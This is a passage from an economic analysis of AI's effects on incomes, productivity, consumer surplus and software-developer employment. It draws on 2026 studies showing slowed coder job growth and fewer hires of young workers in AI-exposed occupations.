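In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) follow Hicks in calling an innovation *labour-saving* if employers want less labour at the existing wage. Such innovations normally make workers worse off unless there is redistribution, and AI seems to them to be one. They say the Luddites acted rationally in opposing textile machines, since nobody was going to compensate them adequately.

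Whether everybody could gain depends on the surrounding economy:

- If people could have bought perfect insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would automatically pay the losers. No such market exists, partly because a cheap policy against AI would have to be older than the idea of AI.
- If redistribution is cheap enough, everyone can be better off. As in the 1,000-person example, this stops being possible when too much of the money is lost in the transfer.
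- If markets work badly, an innovation can make it impossible to keep everyone as well off as before, even with free redistribution.

For the last case, they point to farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods made food prices and farmers' incomes collapse. Many farmers were in debt and couldn't borrow to move to the cities, where there might have been new jobs. City workers suffered too, because farmers had no money to buy manufactured goods. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression and don't claim that AI will follow the same path. But it shows a weakness in the translation example, which assumed that the money saved would create jobs and that the translators could get to them. A laid-off translator who has a mortgage and can't pay for retraining may be unable to move into one of those jobs.

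Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that long-run growth will always leave workers better off, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. Innovators then had a reason to support public education because they needed skilled workers, but owners of sufficiently intelligent machines might not have that reason.

### If AI can do nearly all work

So far the losses have fallen on one profession, or at worst on one class of workers for a time. The translators' customers were other people with incomes, and the translators could look for work that AI didn't do. If AI can do nearly all work, most customers are displaced workers too, and every other occupation faces the same competition.

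Restrepo's paper on this case assumes that some finite amount of computing can do each kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) Once computers do all the bottleneck work, the economy grows as fast as computing power, without needing more people. People can still find paid work, because computing power is scarce and employers would rather save it for other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the model as a formal version of the argument that people would be worth trading with for this reason, even if they were like ants to the AI.

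But wages have a ceiling, because if $20 of computing can do an hour of a translator's work, no employer will pay a translator more than $20 for that hour. Wages settle at or below the cost of equivalent computing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would add only about 10^28, a negligible amount by comparison.

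Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce what such a group produced before, and so could earn their old wages. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add most to output, so moving them can't increase total output. They must therefore be adding at least their old wages where they are, and in this model workers are paid what they add.

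This result is about the total, so a profession whose scarce skill has lost its premium can still be much poorer. The result also depends on the zone having everything that workers used before, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if AI companies outbid the zone for land and energy. Ricardo described a similar problem with horses. If a farmer feeds horses with the food that used to support 50 labourers, the farm may produce more, but the labourers have nothing to live on unless the extra produce is large enough to employ them too. Restrepo answers that AGI would help to increase the supply of land and energy, and that the higher rents would go to people, though only to those who own these resources.

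Thompson and colleagues accept much of Restrepo's model but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and they think it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from there to full automation. They add that materials such as rare earths could remain scarce, and that the owners of AI could gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what they add to output. The last objection seems the most damaging, because the reassuring result depends entirely on competition setting pay, and Restrepo's own model predicts an extreme concentration of income.

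They also doubt that the change would be quick or complete. People watch athletes because the athletes are human, so no amount of computing could replace them. They cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks, people would remain cheaper for employers for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. That estimate dates from 2024 and covers only computer vision, so it is a poor guide to how soon AI will be cheap enough to replace people who work with text, code or proofs.

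### When that might happen

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

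These dates are not forecasts of mass unemployment, because the definition leaves out physical work and few employers would switch to AI that costs five times as much as a person. But the panel may have been too cautious about how fast AI will improve. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

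Economists expect something much milder than Restrepo's limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists gave a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI would outperform all software engineers and run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. In that case, the median economist expected American output in 2050 to be about 25 percent larger than in the group's ordinary forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and AI would cause about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of the population would own 80 percent of the wealth. The economists were very unsure of these forecasts, with an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for the share of adults in the labour force.

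## Who has benefited from AI so far?

In the translation example, the buyers' gains outweighed the translators' losses. Anyone who defends real job losses this way needs evidence of real gains, and forecasts for 2050 are not evidence of how much good AI has already done. By late 2026, researchers had estimated how much working time AI saves, how much it adds to national output, and how much people value chatbots, which most of them use for free.

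### Time saved at work

AI saved American workers 1.4 percent of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming of a representative sample of American adults aged 18 to 64. They ask workers who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and they count all other workers as having saved no time.

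AI saved an average of 2.2 percent of work time across all workers, including those who didn't use it, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that only 39 percent of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, so users saved an average of a little over two hours each. Managers save more than most workers, about 3.5 percent of their work time at the start of 2026, according to FRED's separate series for them.

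AI saves much more time in experiments on single tasks than it does nationally. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) reports controlled studies in which AI cut programmers' time by 13.6 to 55.8 percent. The highest figure comes from an experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server. The national figure is lower mainly because people use AI for only about 6.3 percent of their working hours. On average, an hour of work with AI saves about 20 minutes.

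The survey doesn't show whether saved time led to extra output, because it doesn't ask what people did with the time. Suppose a translator now finishes in 38 hours what used to take 40. The translator could take on more work, which would give customers more translations, or go home early, which would leave output the same and give the translator two hours of leisure. An employer with 20 such translators could also dismiss one and get the same amount of work done. In all three cases, the survey would record the same saving for the translators who remain.

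*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how AI had changed the time they spent on particular tasks and the amount they produced. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, which is practically zero. The paper attributes this to workers still being new to the tools, and predicts that output will rise as they gain experience. Workers' estimates of their own output are also rough, and errors in them would make any real connection look weaker.

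### National productivity

Labour productivity (output per worker or per hour of work) has been growing faster in the United States than it did before the pandemic. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts growth at 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. The latest official figures, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), also show growth of 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

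The survey of working time gives a rough idea of how much of this growth AI could explain. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of hours saved rose by about 0.36 percentage points. If workers had turned every saved minute into output, productivity would have risen by roughly 0.36 percent. Output per worker grew by 2.17 percent over that year, so AI would account for about a sixth of the growth. This isn't a strict upper limit, because it leaves out improvements in quality and any work that AI does without a person using it.

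Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably came from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Alex Imas (2026) disagreed in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. A large upward revision to the official data had convinced him in March that AI's gains were starting to show.

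The strongest sign in Imas's favour comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But this growth had already averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, and the sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. The fast growth could also partly reflect job losses, because output per worker rises when a company dismisses people and produces as much as before.

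No official figure can settle the disagreement, because the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, had to infer its effects from industry data. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity. A small national effect by mid-2026 seems more likely than a large one, because growth sped up too early and workers had saved too little time for AI to explain most of the faster growth. However, Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and AI has improved since.

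### What chatbots are worth to their users

National output also misses much of the benefit of a free product, because it counts what people pay, not what they would have been willing to pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the missing part, the consumer surplus, in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked American users of AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money.

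1. Each person received one offer, which the researchers chose at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.
2. The share of people who refused at each amount gave the researchers a demand curve. If half refuse $10, for example, half of users value a month of AI at more than $10.
3. The area under the curve, up to $500, gave the average value per user.
4. The researchers multiplied this average by the number of users and by 12 months.

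| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

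The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March, 12 percent of people refused even the $500 offer. They account for nearly half of the total surplus if each is counted at $500. If every user valued AI only as much as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion.

The typical user's gain is also small compared with the loss of a career. The median gain is about $138 a year and the average is about $1,500. In the 1,000-person example, each person who lost out had their income fall by $65,000 a year. A chatbot would have to be worth more than 40 times as much to them as to the average user to make up for that.

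In principle, the total surplus of $183 billion would compensate about 2.8 million people who had each lost $65,000 a year. But users receive this benefit as convenience, advice and saved effort, which a government can't tax the way it taxes income. Charging each user more than about $11 a month would probably drive at least half of them away.

The estimate may be too low, because the researchers capped each person's value at $500 and because people might demand more than 12 times the monthly sum to go without AI for a whole year. It may also be too high, because nobody had to give anything up and people answering hypothetical questions can exaggerate.

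Another problem, which matters particularly for workers, is that the question asks about one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A freelance translator whose competitors all use AI might refuse $500 to give it up for a month because they would lose clients without it. The survey would then record a benefit of at least $500 a month, even if the translator would have been better off if nobody had invented AI. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and those who did tended to value it more. It is unknown how much of the surplus comes from this kind of defensive use.

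### Benefits from research

People can also benefit from AI without using it, if it helps someone else make a discovery. Carollo and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists outside the company already use it in their research. Patients benefit only when that research leads to a treatment, which usually takes many years.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. Language models generate many versions of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Bhati reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, an improvement on a method from 1969. It also recovered 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres and sped up part of the training of Google's AI models by 23 percent.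 Anyone can use the new multiplication method, but the other two gains went to Google first. Customers share in them only if Google passes them on through lower prices or better products.

As another example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A better understanding of the equations may eventually help engineers. For now, the most other people can gain from such a result is knowing something new about the world.

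None of these discoveries required anyone to lose a job. As with the AI-designed drug and the programmer, a company can count them as offsetting job losses only to the extent that the technology could not have produced them without also causing those losses.

### Workers, employers and shareholders

Workers who use AI don't seem to have earned much more so far. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official monthly records. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. They also found that some AI users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change the average. Their records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work by themselves.

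Most employers haven't noticed much of a gain either. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In a separate survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. They found higher productivity, and think the matching revenue has probably been slow to arrive.

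The executives in the first survey predicted that, on average, AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from higher output and half from a smaller workforce. But employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

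Most studies find no clear fall in employment so far in the occupations most exposed to AI, but employers may already have turned some of the time AI saves into job cuts that researchers can't detect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates that in the extreme case where employers convert every saved hour into lower employment, an occupation that spends 20 percent of its time working with AI would shrink by about 7 percent. One set of American data allows for a fall of up to about 7.5 percent in such an occupation. These data are therefore consistent both with employers having cut no jobs because of AI and with their having turned all the saved time into job cuts. The calculation assumes that time spent using AI is proportional to an occupation's measured exposure, which may not be true.

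Across the American economy, owners have recently done better than workers. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7 percent of output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Inflation-adjusted hourly compensation rose only 0.7 percent over the year, while profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 percent. AI can hardly be the main cause if its effect on productivity has been small. But if it does raise productivity substantially, these figures are a reason to doubt that workers would automatically get their usual share.

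AI companies may have captured only a small part of the value that consumers get from their products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of American consumer surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025. They note that innovators in the second half of the twentieth century likewise kept only about 3 percent of the total gains from major technologies. The revenue comparison probably understates the companies' share, because it leaves out sales to businesses. It also compares a 2025 revenue forecast with a 2026 surplus, and AI companies' revenues have grown extremely fast, according to Carollo and colleagues.

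Shareholders can also gain before the public does. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so someone who sells AI shares today can collect part of a benefit that AI hasn't yet produced. The buyer takes on the risk that AI never produces it. CSIS describes how technology shares tumbled as investors reconsidered valuations based on such expectations.

### People who don't use AI

Just over half of American adults used generative AI in late 2025. The rest gained nothing directly from chatbots, though they may have benefited from cheaper services or new research. Some have probably lost a little, because data centres have pushed up the prices of goods such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, and Carollo and colleagues find that together these increases raised overall inflation.

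Among people who use AI, the gains extend beyond the rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much users valued AI, and that a college degree made no clear difference. The strongest predictor was how often people used it. Men valued it more than women, and older users more than younger ones.

AI use at work still varies widely between occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. Workers who rarely use AI may have less to fear from it, but they are also unlikely to save much time with it.

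The evidence is weakest for most of the people the companies have promised to benefit. The consumer surplus estimate covers 115 million American users, about 1.4 percent of the world's population, and the Danish study covers another rich country. A chatbot could be worth more to someone who has no doctor or teacher nearby than to an American office worker, but it could be worth nothing to someone without a reliable internet connection. Estimates from rich countries can't show which is more common.

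### Gains that haven't arrived yet

Most of the benefit AI companies hope to bring is still a forecast. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found predictions that AI would add from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest predictions would be close to a quadrillion dollars, more than the world now produces in ten years.

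Job losses happen at a specific time and place, whereas gains from growth may arrive years later and be spread thinly over everybody. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* describes companies that have already carried out mass layoffs because they expected AI to make them dramatically more productive, with mixed results so far. Where the expected productivity doesn't appear, workers have lost their jobs with no gain to offset the loss.

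## Are software developers losing work to AI?

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) argues that if generative AI is going to affect the job market substantially, the effects should appear among programmers first. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but accounted for more than a third of the queries in Anthropic's first report on how people use Claude, and nearly all of those queries were about programming. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, which combines estimates of what AI could do with records of what people use Claude for, ranks computer programmers as the most exposed to AI of about 800 occupations.

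### Jobs, pay and vacancies

Software development is still a large and well-paid occupation. The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median pay was $135,980, compared with $50,980 across all occupations, and the Bureau expects their number to grow by 10 percent by 2035. It counts computer programmers, who mainly write and test code that developers have designed, separately. Their median pay is $100,390, and they are a much smaller group, making up about 0.29 percent of workers in 2022, or roughly 450,000 people, by Crane and Soto's figures.

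The 10 percent projection is weak evidence about AI. The Bureau mentions AI only as something employers will need developers to build. Anthropic also points out that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than simply extending past trends.

Even the official counts would be slow to show a sudden change. The May 2025 estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) combine six rounds of an employer survey, the earliest from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employers had cut thousands of programmers in early 2025, most of the survey answers would have come from before the cuts.

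On the job site Indeed, postings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reported that they had risen by almost 15 percent since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that can carry out whole programming tasks. Postings for all jobs had fallen by 7 percent over the same period. Developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall had returned to theirs.

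The recovery came as much better coding tools spread, which is what one would expect if cheaper code raises demand for software enough to create more work. But 37 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026 came from jobs with AI in the title, so some of it may depend on the boom in AI investment. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase and less senior roles the rest, so demand for less senior roles grew too, though probably more slowly.

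Unemployment among technology workers was 4 percent in November 2025, according to CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring as employers navigate uncertainty*. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The similar increases suggest a weaker job market for everyone more than a particular problem for exposed workers. Recent graduates are having a harder time, with unemployment reaching 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

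Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. But the average can mislead, because if companies hire fewer juniors, the workforce becomes more experienced and average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

### Slower growth in programming jobs

Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, used a monthly survey of American households to compare the growth in the number of employed coders before and after the release of ChatGPT. They define coders as people in the occupations where programming matters most, including developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators. This group made up 3.7 percent of employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million people.

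| Growth in coder employment, percent a year | Before November 2022 | Since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Industries where over a tenth of workers are coders | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Other industries | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The number of coders was still rising, but at about a fifth of the old pace. Growth may have slowed because the industries that employ coders were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose an industry has 100 workers, 40 of them coders, and grows to 110 workers. At the same proportion, it would employ 44 coders. If it employs only 42, something that affects coders in particular must account for the missing two.

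By this measure, something specific to coders has slowed their job growth by about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that adds up to a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs, about 9 percent of coding employment.

Crane and Soto decline to conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of these people would have found work in other occupations, including some good jobs that use programming. 2022 was also an unusual year for software. Interest rates rose from March, people spent less online as the pandemic eased, and a tax change made companies deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once. A statistical test dates the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, although the gap only became wide in mid-2024. The result also weakens when Crane and Soto define coders more narrowly or more broadly, and about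 half of those estimates are no longer statistically significant.

Many people in the industry blame over-hiring during the pandemic. By 2025, employment in the industries with the most coders was close to its pre-pandemic trend, which fits that explanation. But over-hiring doesn't explain why coders then became a smaller share of those industries' staff, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular. That is plausible for software firms but less so for banks and manufacturers, where coders' share of the workforce also slipped.

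### The gap among young workers

The loss is concentrated among young developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment at about 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since late 2022, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 at these firms has fallen sharply. It has fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. The pattern is much the same for customer service representatives, but employment trends differ little by age for stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI.

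Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used ADP's records to compare occupations of all kinds. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

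It would be easy to misread the figure as a loss of 19 percent of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent lower

Only a little over half of the gap comes from a fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. The rest comes from job growth in other occupations, and some of the young people who would have become programmers presumably took those jobs.

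Most of the adjustment has come from companies hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are dismissing more of them. Suppose a company has 100 developers, 10 of whom leave every year, and it normally replaces them with 10 graduates. If it stops replacing them because AI does the junior work, it will have 90 developers a year later without laying anybody off. The 10 graduates it would have hired are displaced, but if they take other jobs or go back to university, they don't appear in the unemployment rate.

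Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they can't yet establish that AI is the cause. Several of their findings point towards it:

- The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked.
- It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.
- Employment has fallen mainly where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where people use it more as an assistant, employment is flat or rising.
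- Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge people acquire through practice.

Other evidence fits that view less well. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of it opened before people used generative AI widely. Their estimates also depend more on the choice of method once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Meng and Chen report that young workers in the same kinds of occupations suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Companies worried about the future may stop hiring junior office workers first.

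With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024. SIEPR considers this more consistent with AI as a cause than a decline beginning in 2022 would be, because the AI of 2022 could do very little of a junior developer's job. The earlier part of the decline probably had other causes, and AI may well account for a growing part of what came later.

### Other evidence on hiring

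Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who carried out Anthropic's study, looked for the same effect in the national household survey. They compared workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with workers whose occupations showed no AI use. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

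Anthropic's researchers also looked at how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people entered occupations exposed to AI has been on average 14 percent lower than in 2022, while workers over 25 saw no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Anthropic also sells the product whose effects it is measuring, though a company trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to publish this result.

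Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau used government records instead of a survey or one company's payroll data. According to Meng and Chen's summary of the study, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4 percent in exposed groups relative to others by mid-2025, and higher interest rates explain up to a quarter of that. Subtracting the full quarter leaves a fall of about 9 percent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some of Tucker's trends may also have begun before ChatGPT.

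Tucker's groups are combinations of industries and states, so the result could reflect which firms were growing. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job postings to study hiring within firms, and found slower hiring of junior workers. They call generative AI "seniority-biased", meaning that it favours experienced workers.

Danish data give a reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of the decline in young workers' employment. Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect of AI on Danish workers' earnings or hours, also looked at people early in their careers. Employment of young workers had declined in Denmark too, but according to Meng and Chen the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. Those workplaces should have cut back the most if AI were the main cause. The finding isn't conclusive, since workers elsewhere use AI without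 encouragement and employers can freeze hiring in anticipation of AI they haven't yet adopted.

Some studies find the opposite effect. Baird and colleagues (2026) found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found rising employment in sectors more exposed to AI. Growing firms have more money for both new tools and new staff, so neither result shows that AI created the jobs. Early versions of Copilot also needed a programmer at the keyboard, so they are a poor guide to the effects of systems that can finish a task alone. But these results make it hard to argue that AI coding tools always reduce junior hiring.

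### How much the studies that find no effect can rule out

The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast, has found little out of the ordinary so far. This could be because there is no effect or because the measurements are too rough to reveal one. In November 2026, Meng and Chen tried to work out which.

They repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the household survey for early 2022 to early 2026. Employment had grown about 1.3 percent more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, with a margin of error from about 5 percent less growth to nearly 8 percent more. By their figures, in the extreme case where all the time AI saves becomes lost employment, exposed occupations would have shrunk by 4 to 5 percent relative to the others. Even an effect that large is within the margin of error.

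A second comparison, using economist Bharat Chandar's method, also failed to rule this out. A third used official data on 686 occupations. Its standard error, a measure of how imprecise an estimate is, would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent to rule out the extreme case.

None of this is evidence that employers cut those jobs, and the best estimate from the first comparison is a small gain in employment. The result is also close, since one version of the Budget Lab comparison excluded the extreme case until Meng and Chen ran their simulation with many more repetitions. They also chose some details of the method after seeing the results.

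The same imprecision helps explain why some studies find no effect while others find a large gap among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the workers in ADP's sample. If an occupation with that age mix lost 19 percent of its youngest workers and nobody else, its total employment would fall by about 1.4 percent, far too little for the Budget Lab comparison to detect. A profession can therefore hire far fewer newcomers while its total employment looks normal.

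### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs. A June 2026 Outlook Business article cited by SIEPR reported that AI had overtaken all other reasons for job cuts. But a company chooses the reason it gives, and "AI has made us more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". SIEPR also cites reports that Sam Altman thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs and that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, considers AI a convenient excuse for overstaffed firms. Both men have a financial interest in AI and a reason to play down the job losses it causes, so their opinions aren't conclusive.

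The question is hard to answer partly because AI can lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work. A company might dismiss 500 developers because AI now writes their code, because it expects AI to do so next year, or because it wants to spend their salaries on computing power. In SIEPR's view, some layoffs have this last motive. The developers lose their jobs in all three cases, but AI has taken over their tasks only in the first.

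Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers in exposed occupations has adjusted mainly through hiring rather than departures. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR describes, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has had any impact on their employment, and equal numbers report gains and losses. Both findings are evidence against AI replacing large numbers of employees, which should increase departures and show up in employers' confidential reports.

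One study in SIEPR's review found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent in the two years after adoption, mostly at the firms that spent the most per employee. Success probably explains part of that growth, since firms that are doing well can afford both AI and new staff. Even so, the growth is hard to reconcile with mass replacement, which should also make firms that spend heavily on AI shrink relative to others.

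Companies' announcements therefore claim far more than researchers can confirm, although some smaller layoffs probably result from automation. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR see AI's effects more in merged roles and in vacancies that companies decide not to fill. Crane and Soto explain why companies could leave jobs unfilled even before AI raises productivity. Hiring and firing are both expensive, so a firm that expects to need fewer programmers soon may wait rather than hire.

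### Fewer juniors now, fewer experienced developers later

Companies hire junior developers partly for the work they can do now and partly for what they will be able to do in five or ten years. AI can already do much of the routine work, but it doesn't turn a graduate into an experienced developer.

Suppose an industry has 100 senior developers, and six leave every year. It hires 10 juniors a year, and six of each year's hires become seniors after five years, so the number of seniors stays at 100. Then the industry cuts its hiring to eight juniors a year. The number of seniors stays the same for five years, because the juniors promoted in those years were hired before the cut. After that, only about 4.8 juniors a year become seniors, while six seniors leave. Ten years after the cut, the industry has 94 seniors, and it can't quickly replace the missing six because training them takes five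 years.

An individual employer has little reason to prevent this. A company that trains juniors pays for their mistakes and for the time senior staff spend teaching them, and a competitor can then hire them away. If AI makes juniors less useful in their first years, the company gets less back for what it spends on training and has more reason to leave the training to other employers.

Experienced developers may become more valuable because someone has to check the code AI produces. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) describes records from more than 10,000 developers in which completed code changes rose by 98 percent and the time spent reviewing them rose by 91 percent. Review is the bottleneck in such a team, and few junior developers can do it well. Farrag expects a skills shortage to follow.

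Researchers disagree about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. In the experiments that SIEPR reviews, less experienced workers usually gain the most. Beginners gained the most from Copilot in the web-server experiment, and new staff at a call centre resolved 30 percent more problems an hour. Bhati sees the opposite with more recent tools, with experienced engineers gaining more while newcomers let the AI do the work and underperform. The evidence for this is indirect, because the data Bhati relies on compare people by their experience of using Claude rather than their experience of engineering.

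The effect on beginners may depend on the tool. An assistant that completes a line of code makes a beginner faster, while an agent that completes the whole assignment may leave the beginner only to judge the result, which beginners do badly. Farrag cites evidence that novices who gain 30 to 40 percent in productivity lose some of their skill. A company might therefore employ as many juniors as before and still end up with fewer capable seniors.

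Computer science enrolment also fell in autumn 2026. Students who started a four-year degree that autumn would graduate in 2030, so the fall can't have contributed to the present gap. From then on, it will make the gap harder to interpret, because a small number of young developers could mean that few people applied rather than that employers turned them away. It also adds to the risk of a later shortage of graduates, if students overreact to news about AI and demand for developers recovers.

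How much a shortage of senior developers would matter depends on whether AI can do their work by the mid-2030s. If it can, companies won't need the seniors they failed to train, but today's seniors will be losing their jobs too. If it can't, customers will pay more for software, and the juniors whom companies turned away in the 2020s will have lost careers that the economy needed.

### The size of the loss and who bears it

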